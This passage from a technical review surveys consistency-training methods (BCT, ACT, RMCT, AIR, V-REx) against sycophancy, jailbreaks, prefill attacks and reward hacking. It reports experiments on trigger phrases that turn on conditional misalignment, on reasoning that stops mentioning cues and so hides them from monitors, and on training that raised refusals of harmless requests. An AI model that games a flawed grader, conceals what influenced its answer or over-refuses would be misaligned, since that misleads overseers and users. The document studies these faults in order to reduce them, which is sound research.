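They tested the method on Llama 2 7B, using GPT-4 to compare the responses with those from ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method 40.4% of the time and ordinary PPO 25.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Without the group penalty, the figures were 31.1% and 30.1%, so most of the gain came from that penalty. However, the two groups contained different tasks, not variants of the same one, and a single reward model scored both. The improvement is evidence that equalising reward can produce better responses, but it provides little information about prompt-specific shortcuts.

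### A worked example

Suppose one grader scores responses to the plain request for the fake website, and a second scores responses to the request with the factory story. Both share a quirk of preferring padding, giving 1.00 to a concise refusal and 1.15 to one padded with repeated headings. The second grader also wrongly gives 1.40 to a response that sympathises with the user and builds the site, while the first gives such a response 0. The penalty is λ = 1 if the policy builds the site on one variant and refuses on the other.

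| Policy | Plain request | With story | Total | Total after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses concisely on both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Refuses the plain request with padding, builds the site for the story | 1.15 | 1.40 | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| Refuses with padding on both | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Without the penalty, the policy with the shortcut gets the highest reward. With any λ above 0.25, padded refusals get a higher reward than the shortcut, and the model stops building the site. But no λ gives concise refusals a higher reward than padded ones, because neither policy incurs the penalty. To remove the padding, the developer needs a better grader or tie training.

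Building the site on both variants would also avoid the penalty. It earns only 1.40 here, because the grader for the plain request gives it 0. If that grader gave it 0.95, slightly less than a refusal, the total would be 2.35, more than the padded refusals earn. The penalty would then have spread the shortcut to a request that the model used to refuse.

### Five premises

The argument that consistency removes a prompt-specific shortcut needs all of the following to be true:

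1. The variants call for the same behaviour.
2. The shortcut earns extra reward on some variants only.
3. The policy meets the penalty by dropping the shortcut, not by spoiling good behaviour.
4. The reference behaviour is good.
5. The training variants resemble those the model meets later.

A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" may know the answer, so the hint may be relevant. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with such hints. They used BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches the model's attention patterns. They tested the models on questions that the models had answered wrongly without a hint, adding a hint at either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half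 of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop for correct hints differed from the drop for wrong ones by between −2 and +7 percentage points.

If a hint should count as evidence, the question with the hint and the question without it are different tasks, and training a model to answer both the same way discards information. Pres and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which users state their values and want responses that respect them. Responses should then match only for users whose values agree.

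The padded refusals in the worked example are a counterexample to the premise that a shortcut is rewarded on only some variants. The method of checking consistency can create another. If a reward model trained on human feedback scores how well two responses match, the policy may learn to exploit that model too, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge. If the model rated any two vague responses as equivalent, the policy could avoid the consistency penalty by being vague on every variant.

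A policy can also become consistent by relying less on the question. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that favours D appears to resist every hint that names another letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure, which treated any wrong answer as following the hint and excluded questions whose correct answer was the letter the model favoured. On this measure, RMCT made Gemma only 18% less likely to follow hints placed just after the answer options.

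A similar problem arises when a model gives everything nearly the same rating, and Oesterheld guards against it by dividing the model's inconsistency by the variance of its ratings across the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the factory example, note that a policy penalized for differences in reward between variants can close the gap by doing worse on the better variant. Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency with an ordinary objective that rewards helpful, specific responses.

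Another weakness is that BCT's training target is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, whether or not it is right. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, 239 of the hints named the correct answer. Without the hint, Gemma answered 144 of those questions wrong, so BCT trained it to give the wrong answer despite a correct hint. For Llama, this happened on 114 questions. Correcting or removing the wrong targets did not teach the models to distinguish good hints from bad ones, and mostly made the training less effective. Consistency training can even strengthen a fault that is already stable, as Africa and Mani found with sycophantic models.

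Finally, a model may be consistent only on variants like those in training. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question, and the benefit usually faded when they moved the hint after the answer options. To check whether later hints were simply more persuasive, they compared hints that the original model followed at similar rates in both places. ACT reduced Llama's following of wrong hints by 82% when the hints came before the options, but by only 17% when they came after. The hint's position mattered much less for Llama after RMCT.

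Placing BCT's training hints at four different positions made the method also work for hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the front. More varied training prompts can thus make a model consistent across a wider range of prompts, but they sometimes reduce the benefit in cases that training had already covered.

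## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt

A model that behaves badly when a prompt contains a certain cue often behaves well without it, so the developer may already have a good response to train on. BCT trains the model to give that response when the cue is present, and ACT trains it to reproduce the internal activations that precede the response. Researchers have mostly tried the two methods on sycophancy and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around the model's refusal. Sycophancy also occurs in released products. Pres and colleagues recount that OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users grew frustrated with how much it agreed with them.

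### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

The step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer can be reasoning that justifies whichever answer the prompt favours. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) to correct this. In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a plain question about oil spills by reasoning that spills usually make nutrients less available. When the prompt favoured the opposite answer, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients, and did not mention the cue.

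BCT fine-tunes the model to give its own clean-prompt answer, reasoning included, after the wrapped prompt. With *x*_c for the clean prompt, *x*_w for the wrapped one and π₀ for the original model, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x_w), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_c)$$

This training can be done without knowing the right answer to each question. In the training data, each cue pointed to an option chosen at random, so some cues were correct. If every cue had been wrong, the model could have learned another shortcut, which is to avoid whatever the user suggests.

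Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 of these pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions paired with the model's own answers. In every cue, a user suggested an answer, but the wording varied across 64 paraphrases and the cue's position also varied. They also trained a control model on its own answers to clean prompts to measure how much of any change came from extra fine-tuning alone.

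The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it than when it did not. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| A worked example in the prompt has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
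| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A black square marks the option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt contains an argument for the option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The options change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight kinds of cue not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the other eight by 37%, compared with 12% for the control. The average reduction on the other cues fell to 20% when training used only one wording of the user's suggestion.

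BCT did not make the model less sensitive to the order of answer options or more consistent across ten paraphrases of the same question. It could not have targeted option order directly, because every multiple-choice prompt lists its options in some order, so no clean version exists. The model seems to have learned to discount text that favours an answer, but not to ignore everything irrelevant.

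BCT reduced accuracy on clean questions only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as in the control. But on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, because the model had started to disregard some text that it needed.

### Copying the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study. A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A cue can change the response only by changing some of these numbers.

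In its first experiment, the team recorded the residual stream while Gemma 2 2B processed a clean question, then substituted the recorded values while it processed the same question with a user's wrong suggestion. The model avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the values at only one layer gave 65%.

ACT trains the model to produce the clean values without help. Its loss is

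$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_w) - \text{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_c)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at token *t* after layer *ℓ*, θ is the model's current parameters, and θ₀ is its original parameters. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the clean activations fixed during training, so the loss can fall only if the wrapped activations move towards them. If both could move, the model might instead process the plain question as though the cue were there.

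The average covers only the longest ending the two prompts share. If a user writes "I like answer A" before asking the question, the shared ending is the question and its options. A token's activations depend on everything before it, so the remark has already altered them, and training can undo the change. If the remark comes last, the shared ending may be only the few tokens that close every prompt. Irpan and colleagues adopted this restriction because matching activations at all positions made the model's behaviour diverge. They expected it to weaken ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, though ACT still had some effect on those.

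### Results on Gemma and Gemini

For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions with a user's suggestion and tested them on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with a wrong suggestion added to each. They compared BCT and ACT with DPO and with fine-tuning on answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DPO, they used the model's response to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its response to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the wrong suggestion.

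| Model | Untrained | Older model's answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

BCT and ACT improved every Gemma model by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini had less room to improve. BCT raised its score by three points, and ACT's 0.7-point gain is within the margin of error. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic, and the paper does not explain why.

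Training on the older model's answers harmed Gemini the most, reducing its accuracy on unmodified questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, its accuracy was 89.1%. BCT has a practical advantage because the model supplies its own training answers and doesn't have to imitate a weaker model. Developers who change their rules about what to refuse can also regenerate the answers without rewriting a dataset.

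The sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, and the paper describes the training suggestions as wrong too, so a model that had learned to avoid the user's suggested answer would have done well. Accuracy on questions without suggestions cannot reveal this habit, but a test with correct suggestions could.

For jailbreaks, the team wrapped each harmful instruction in several ways. They kept only the pairs in which the original model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. This filter ensures that the model copies good behaviour, whereas Africa and Mani studied models for which the copied behaviour is not good. The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests, so low rates are better. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, so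 high rates are better.

| Training | Complied, ClearHarm | Complied, WildguardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests on ClearHarm, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Ordinary users would see fewer of these refusals, since the test requests are designed to resemble harmful ones. The tests use only 86 XSTest prompts and 105 WildJailbreak prompts, so each rate is uncertain by up to about ten points either way. Irpan and colleagues included no harmless requests in the training data to teach the model when to answer, and they expect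 that adding some would reduce these refusals.

The argument for fresh answers is weaker here than for sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash is only one generation older than the model being trained, and its answers gave a reasonable balance between safety and helpfulness. On Gemma 3 4B, training on answers from Gemma 2 cut compliance on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while BCT cut it only to 33.7%.

BCT and ACT also change the model differently. As BCT trained Gemma 3 4B to respond alike to prompts with and without the cue, the distance between its activations on the two prompts grew. ACT reduced that distance but hardly lowered BCT's loss. Similar responses therefore do not show that the model has stopped representing the cue internally.

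### Matching other parts of the network

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two methods related to ACT in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. One matches attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The other matches activations inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately within a layer. They tested both, along with BCT and ACT, on sycophancy in five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters.

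For kinds of cue not used in training, an average of 78% of the original effect remained after BCT, compared with 19% after MLP matching, 4% after ACT and 2% after attention matching. BCT also did not reduce compliance with jailbreaks. The models complied with an average of 35% of ClearHarm requests before training, 36% after BCT and 27% after attention matching. However, attention matching raised Qwen3-4B's compliance from 6% to 27%.

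These results contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, and the choice of models does not explain why, because both teams trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT. Its compliance on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0% in Irpan and colleagues' study but went from 49% to 51% in Gautam and colleagues' study. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and had at least 830 examples. Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA, and only 164 of their harmful requests passed the filter for this model, so their BCT models may have had too little training. Neither paper's ranking of the methods is safe to rely on until someone runs both set-ups side by side.

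Even the methods that almost eliminated the effect of hints in multiple-choice questions did little to reduce another form of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's views. A separate test reveals a user's views on politics, philosophy or language research and checks whether the model agrees. A model without sycophancy would agree 50% of the time. The five models agreed about 90% of the time before training and between 78% and 84% afterwards, depending on the method.

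ACT and attention matching cannot correct some faults, such as compliance with prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's own response. Every prompt token comes before those words, so its activations are the same with or without the attack, and the loss for either method is zero from the start. BCT can still train the model on the words that follow. Prefill attacks raised compliance by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 36 in Gemma 3 27B, and BCT reduced both increases to zero on 50 test attacks.

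A similar difficulty arises in long conversations. When a simulated user rejected every answer for 20 turns, Gemma 3 27B produced strongly distressed text in 62% of final turns on everyday tasks. BCT, with calm answers as targets, reduced this to zero. ACT and the other two internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. The clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the conversation had no counterpart for these methods to match.

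The calm model did worse than the original when Gautam and colleagues placed biographical facts about a violent historical figure after a question, to see whether it would take on that person's outlook. On a scale where 100 is best, the average score fell from 77.8 before training to 48.0 after it. They suspect that learning to stay cooperative under criticism also made the model more cooperative with role-play. When the same facts came before the question, the score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 after training, so testing only one order would have given a misleading result.

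Training against one fault sometimes reduced another. After BCT on jailbreak prompts, the effect of hints on Gemma 3 27B fell to 42% of its original size, although the training included no sycophancy prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general resistance to misleading context. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the same training's failure to reduce jailbreaks.

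### Removing a trigger phrase

In one experiment, training had made the model's bad behaviour depend on the prompt. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Developers can contain this with inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they add a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, describing the model as one that gives reckless sports advice but is otherwise helpful and harmless. The model learns to associate the bad behaviour with that description and mostly behaves well without it.

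The phrase then works as a trigger for misaligned answers. Gautam and Shah's *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training* describes the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Without the phrase, a judge model rated almost none of the answers as misaligned. With the phrase restored, it rated between 28.9% and 40.4% of them as misaligned, depending on the model tested.

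To remove the trigger's effect, the team sampled 200 responses from each model to prompts without the trigger phrase, added the phrase to the start of those prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting pairs for one pass. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the phrase by 96% to 100%. Continued training on 200 ordinary instructions reduced the rate only partly, so additional fine-tuning alone does not fully account for the effect. Similar experiments with risky financial advice and bad medical advice gave the same result.

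The models had learned to ignore more than the exact phrase. In the sports experiment, paraphrases of it and prompts that implied the same attitude without stating it produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. The exception in the other two experiments was a general instruction to be evil, which still produced misaligned answers in roughly 11% to 17% of cases.

A reader of the post asked whether the training might teach a model to ignore system prompts whatever they say. One of the researchers replied that it might well ignore instructions to give harmful advice, and proposed including an explanation of the refusal in the target responses. There is a hint of this in the results for the instruction to be evil. Before this fine-tuning, the models gave misaligned answers under that instruction 60.1% of the time on average, and the trained models follow it much less. That is welcome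 in this case but would be a fault if it extended to legitimate instructions, which the experiment did not test.

This result is the closest BCT comes to removing a prompt-specific shortcut. Training had created the behaviour, which depended on a feature of the prompt, and a good response could be obtained from a prompt without that feature. The main difference is that the model learned the behaviour from examples rather than from a grader's rewards.

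### Cues that disappear from the reasoning

Developers can read a model's reasoning to find out what influenced an answer, if the reasoning mentions it. BCT's target responses never mention a cue, and every word of them counts in the loss. A model can therefore lower the loss by dropping the sentence "the user seems to prefer B", even if it still chooses B. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation.

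The models in the first BCT experiment rarely mentioned the cues they followed even before training, so BCT could do little to reduce such mentions. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue. When the cue was a user's suggestion, GPT-3.5 mentioned it in only 4% of responses before BCT and in none after. The models never mentioned most other kinds of cue, either before or after training.

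RMCT, the rate-matching method, does not directly constrain the wording. For hints in multiple-choice questions, it matches the rate at which the model chooses the option the hint favours. The algorithm has five steps.

1. The model answers the clean prompt and the wrapped prompt *N* times each.
2. A program sets *T* to 1 for each response that chooses the hinted option and to 0 for the rest.
3. The averages of *T* give two rates, *p*_c for the clean prompt and *p*_w for the wrapped one.
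4. Each response to the wrapped prompt receives a reward according to whether it moves *p*_w towards *p*_c.
5. GRPO updates the model, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

The reward for response *i* is

$$r_i = -(p_w - p_c)(T_i - p_w)$$

Suppose the model chooses the hinted option in 40% of responses to the wrapped prompt and 5% of responses to the clean one. A response that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and a response that does not follow it gets +0.14, so training discourages following the hint. If the rates are equal, every reward is zero. If the wrapped rate falls below 5%, the signs reverse and training encourages the hinted option, so the model has no lasting incentive to avoid whatever the user suggests.

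The rewards shrink as the two rates converge, but the updates may not. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation in the usual way, the size of the gap cancels out, so at a given wrapped rate, a two-point gap produces as large an update as a 35-point gap. Imran and colleagues used 128 responses per prompt. With that many responses, a measured rate of 40% typically varies by about four points by chance, so once the true rates are close, the direction of a single update is partly random.

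The experiments always used the clean prompt as the reference, but the method can also pull the rates on any set of variants towards their average or towards the lowest rate among them. This would suit variants such as two question formats, where neither is the plain version of the other.

### How rate matching compares with BCT

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of cue, in which the user gives an argument for a wrong option and claims to have read it somewhere. They tested the models on that cue and five others, using multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. BCT used 2,048 wrapped questions and the same number of ordinary instructions. RMCT used only 64 questions but needed more compute than BCT, because it had to generate 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total.

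On the trained cue, both methods made the models switch to the hinted option significantly less often, and BCT had the larger effect. On the other five cues, the two methods reduced switching in Llama by about the same amount. In GPT-OSS, only RMCT reduced switching significantly on average, mainly because BCT increased it on one cue, in which the conversation already contains a wrong answer attributed to the model and the user asks for an explanation.

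The team also counted how often responses mentioned the hint on questions where it had changed the answer. BCT reduced these mentions substantially in both models, on the trained cue and on average across the others. A control that applied BCT to two copies of the clean prompt left the number of mentions almost unchanged, so the drop came from matching responses across different prompts. RMCT caused no significant drop on any of the five untrained cues, and in GPT-OSS the average rose. It did significantly reduce GPT-OSS's mentions of the trained cue. If responses that mention a hint also tend to follow it, a reward against following the hint also discourages mentioning it.

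Some of BCT's apparent obfuscation could be a measurement artefact. The questions were so hard that the models answered at most about a quarter correctly, and the team sampled one response per prompt, so some answers must have switched to the hinted option by chance. As training removes the switches caused by the hint, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and these responses should be less likely to mention the hint. This cannot explain the whole effect, because on the untrained cues BCT and RMCT reduced switching in Llama equally, but only BCT reduced how often the model mentioned the cue.

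The tests also counted any text that would make no sense without the hint as a mention of it, even an indirect reference that a person monitoring the model might miss. They therefore probably overstate how useful the reasoning would be to a monitor, with or without BCT.

Because RMCT leaves the rest of the response free, a model could match the rates in ways nobody intended, for instance by favouring one letter whatever the question. A developer using RMCT would need to monitor accuracy and the spread of answers as well as the rate being matched.

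### Hand-picked cues and ready-made faults

Researchers chose every cue in these experiments, and they already knew that even the cues kept out of training could sway a model. Chua and colleagues also chose test questions on which GPT-3.5 had reacted strongly to the cues. The results are good evidence that training on one known cue can weaken some others, but weaker evidence about a cue that nobody has thought of, because a developer who does not know which feature of a prompt matters cannot write a version without it.

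The models also had these faults before the experiments began, except for those fine-tuned with the trigger phrase. Sycophancy in Gemma or GPT-3.5 may come from graders who favored agreement, from the pretraining text, or both. None of these studies trained a model with a noisy grader and watched the fault appear.

The origin of a shortcut affects how hard it is to remove. BCT and ACT run after the original training, when no grader is rewarding the model for agreeing with users. In reinforcement learning with a flawed grader, the consistency penalty would have to outweigh a reward that keeps favouring the shortcut, and a model trained beforehand to ignore the cue could relearn the shortcut. To test this directly, researchers could give the grader a known bias on one variant of each task and train two copies of a model, one with a consistency penalty and one without. They could use the environment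 that Wang and colleagues built for adding biases to a judge, provided the bias applied to only some of the prompts.

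## Tying open-ended prompts to prompts with checkable answers

Wang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the factory example, add a consistency penalty during reinforcement learning, while the model is still training on the flawed grader's rewards. Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses the task variants that a program can grade, such as the multiple-choice version of the website request, as anchors for the open-ended variants, which need a judge. AIR pushes the average reward on each open-ended variant towards the average reward on the anchors.

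### Penalising any difference in reward

A simpler penalty would treat all variants alike. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, introduced such a penalty, called V-REx, for models trained on data from several environments. It has the same aim as invariant risk minimisation but only asks that the average loss, or risk, be equal in every environment. For a policy, the risk *R* on a variant is minus its average reward. With one anchor *a* and one open variant *o*, Wang and colleagues write the V-REx objective as

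$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2$$

The second term is λ times the variance of the two risks. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla L = \Big[\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(R_a - R_o)\Big]\nabla R_a + \Big[\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(R_a - R_o)\Big]\nabla R_o$$

Suppose the anchor's risk is 0.1, the open variant's is 0.6 and λ is 4. The coefficient of ∇*R*ₐ is then 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the coefficient of ∇*R*ₒ is 1.5. Because training moves against the gradient, the negative coefficient pushes the anchor's risk up. If training fails to improve the model's free text, it can still lower the loss by making the model get more multiple-choice questions wrong. Raising the anchor's risk to 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.56, and the loss keeps falling until the anchor's risk reaches 0.35.

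Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever λ exceeds 1 divided by the gap between the risks, which is 2 in the example. Above that threshold, some change to the parameters lowers the loss while making the anchor worse, unless the anchor's gradient is zero or the two gradients lie along the same line.

The theorem says that such a change exists, not that training will make it. In the example, a small training step changes the anchor's risk by an amount proportional to

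$$0.5\,\lVert\nabla R_a\rVert^2 - 1.5\,\nabla R_a \cdot \nabla R_o$$

The anchor therefore gets worse only if the two gradients have little in common, with a dot product below a third of the anchor gradient's squared length. If choosing "decline" from a list and declining in free text use the same skill, improving one improves the other, and the anchor improves despite its negative coefficient. This last step isn't in the paper but follows from its formula.

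A worse score on the easier variant can also be the right outcome. Krueger and colleagues trained classifiers on coloured images of handwritten digits. In training, a digit's colour predicted its label better than its shape did, and in the test the link with colour was reversed. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test. V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%, although some of the results in this comparison depended on tuning with the test set. Its training accuracy was lower because it is meant to reduce reliance on colour. On a standard suite of image tasks, however, V-REx performed about as well as ordinary training.

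The same paper warns that V-REx cannot distinguish a model that has learned too little from a task that is inherently noisier, so it may force equally bad predictions everywhere. This matters for prompt variants because a multiple-choice question is often easier than the same question in free text, and its grader is usually more accurate, so a difference in reward need not come from a shortcut.

### Holding the anchor fixed

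AIR changes which side of the gap the penalty can move. For all open variants *c* of a task, its penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{AIR}} = \sum_{c} \big(R_c - \text{sg}[R_a]\big)^2$$

The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the anchor's risk as a constant, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the risk on the open variants. With the risks above and a weight of 1, which makes the penalty as large as it was under V-REx, the coefficient of ∇*R*ₒ is still 1.5, but that of ∇*R*ₐ is now +0.5, which comes entirely from the ordinary objective of lowering the anchor's risk.

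ACT also uses a stop-gradient, but its reference is the original model's activations, which never change. AIR's reference comes from the current policy, so it changes as the policy gets better or worse at the anchors. The model also uses the same parameters for the anchors as for everything else, so an update meant for free text can still make it worse at the anchors, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

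A developer cannot differentiate the average reward directly, because it depends on which responses the policy happens to sample. Policy-gradient methods get round this with the identity

$$\nabla R_c = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

In words, raising the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward lowers the risk on average. Applied to the AIR penalty, the identity produces one extra term in the training objective for each response *y* to an open prompt *x*:

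$$\lambda\,\Delta_x\, r(y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad \Delta_x = \bar r_{\text{anchor}} - \bar r_x$$

Here Δ is the anchors' average reward minus the open prompt's. Training holds Δ and *r* fixed and changes only the probability. One full training step runs as follows.

1. The data loader picks a task and a set of its prompts that includes both anchors and open variants.
2. The policy generates three responses to each prompt, and the graders score them.
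3. The algorithm computes GRPO advantages separately for each prompt.
4. It averages the rewards on the anchor prompts to get the reference.
5. For each open prompt, it subtracts the prompt's average reward from the reference to get Δ.
6. It updates the policy to maximise the GRPO objective plus the AIR term, which applies to open prompts only.

### One update on each side of the anchor

Suppose the policy answers the free-text request for the fake website three times, building the site once, refusing curtly once and refusing constructively once. All three responses use the required layout, which adds 1.25 to the judge's score, so their total rewards are 0.25, 2.50 and 3.75, with a mean of 2.17. The paper does not give the rewards for safety anchors, so assume they match those in mathematics, where a correct answer earns 2.50 and a wrong one −1.00, plus 1.25 for layout. A policy that always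 picks the right letter then has an anchor average of 3.75, and Δ is +1.58. A policy that is right a third of the time has an anchor average of 1.42, and Δ is −0.75. The last two columns of the table give λΔ*r* for these two cases, using the paper's λ of 0.0008.

| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | AIR term, anchors at 3.75 | AIR term, anchors at 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the website | 0.25 | −1.32 | +0.00032 | −0.00015 |
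| Refuses curtly | 2.50 | +0.23 | +0.00317 | −0.00150 |
| Refuses constructively | 3.75 | +1.09 | +0.00475 | −0.00225 |

When the open variant's reward is lower than its anchors' reward, AIR raises the probability of all three responses, and of the best one most. Because probabilities sum to one, over many samples the better responses gain at the expense of the worse ones. When the open variant's reward is higher, AIR lowers the probability of all three, and of the best one most. Wang and colleagues intend this reversal to limit reward hacking, reasoning that a free-text reward higher than the reliable anchor reward is probably spurious.

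In the table, the 1.25 for layout cancels out of the GRPO advantages, but AIR multiplies by the raw reward. The 1.25 raises the website's reward from −1.00 to +0.25, so AIR slightly encourages the website when the anchors are doing well. This effect roughly cancels over many samples, but with only three responses per prompt it adds noise. Subtracting the group's mean reward before multiplying by Δ would remove much of this noise.

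### The training runs

The team trained Qwen-2.5-14B for 3,000 steps on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematics tasks. The safety tasks came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Their anchors required answers in a format a program could check, and their open variants used common jailbreak templates. The moral tasks came from the MoralChoice dataset, with clear-cut scenarios as anchors and open dilemmas as variants. The mathematics tasks came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with multiple-choice and true-or-false versions as anchors.

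The frozen copy of the model that graded open safety answers also graded the open moral ones, checking them against the dataset's criteria. An answer scored 2.5 for a confident yes, −1.0 for a likely violation and −0.5 for an uncertain verdict. In mathematics, a program graded the open variants too, by comparing the final answer with the correct one, so the anchors had no unreliable grader to correct in that domain.

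The comparison covered six training methods, with GRPO and GSPO each used alone, with V-REx and with AIR. GSPO is related to GRPO but clips changes in the probability of whole responses. All six methods trained on the same groups of prompts, including the anchors, so AIR's advantage cannot come from having seen checkable questions that the other methods lacked. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, regraded the answers to the open-ended prompts for the final results.

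### Results

The table gives group accuracy, the share of tasks on which the model succeeded on every variant. In each cell, the first figure is for the test set that resembles the training prompts and the second is for the out-of-distribution set.

| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15% / 13.73% | 34.31% / 14.71% | 64.60% / 40.71% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.40% / 8.82% | 7.15% / 3.68% | 60.71% / 42.48% |
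| GRPO with AIR | 84.62% / 60.78% | 59.85% / 47.79% | 63.72% / 61.06% |
| GSPO | 70.19% / 16.67% | 40.15% / 19.12% | 65.49% / 54.87% |
| GSPO with V-REx | 33.20% / 12.75% | 10.80% / 11.76% | 58.94% / 45.13% |
| GSPO with AIR | 98.08% / 63.73% | 65.69% / 49.26% | 68.14% / 51.33% |

On out-of-distribution safety tasks, adding AIR to GRPO raised group accuracy from 13.73% to 60.78%, while adding V-REx instead lowered it to 8.82%. GPT-5.2, the best commercial model, scored 26.47% without training on these tasks. AIR's gain over GRPO was smaller in moral reasoning, at 33 points compared with 47 on safety.

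The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and its abstract reports improvements of 12.71% and 33.49%. These are percentage-point differences, averaged over the three domains under GRPO. Group accuracy rose from 56.69% to 69.40% on the first test set and from 23.05% to 56.54% on the second. The relative gains are 22% and 145%.

AIR raised group accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two declines, which the averages don't show, were both in mathematics. With GRPO, AIR lowered group accuracy on the first test set by 0.88 points, or one task out of 113. With GSPO, it lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 3.54 points, or four tasks.

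Group accuracy magnifies small changes in accuracy per prompt. On the first safety test, accuracy per prompt rose from 96.92% to 98.46% when the team added AIR to GRPO. With ten variants per task and independent errors, those rates would produce group accuracies of 73% and 86%, close to the reported 71% and 85%. A general drop in errors would therefore produce the gain on that test without any special effect on consistency. Out of distribution, accuracy per prompt rose much more, from 73.04% to 88.24%.

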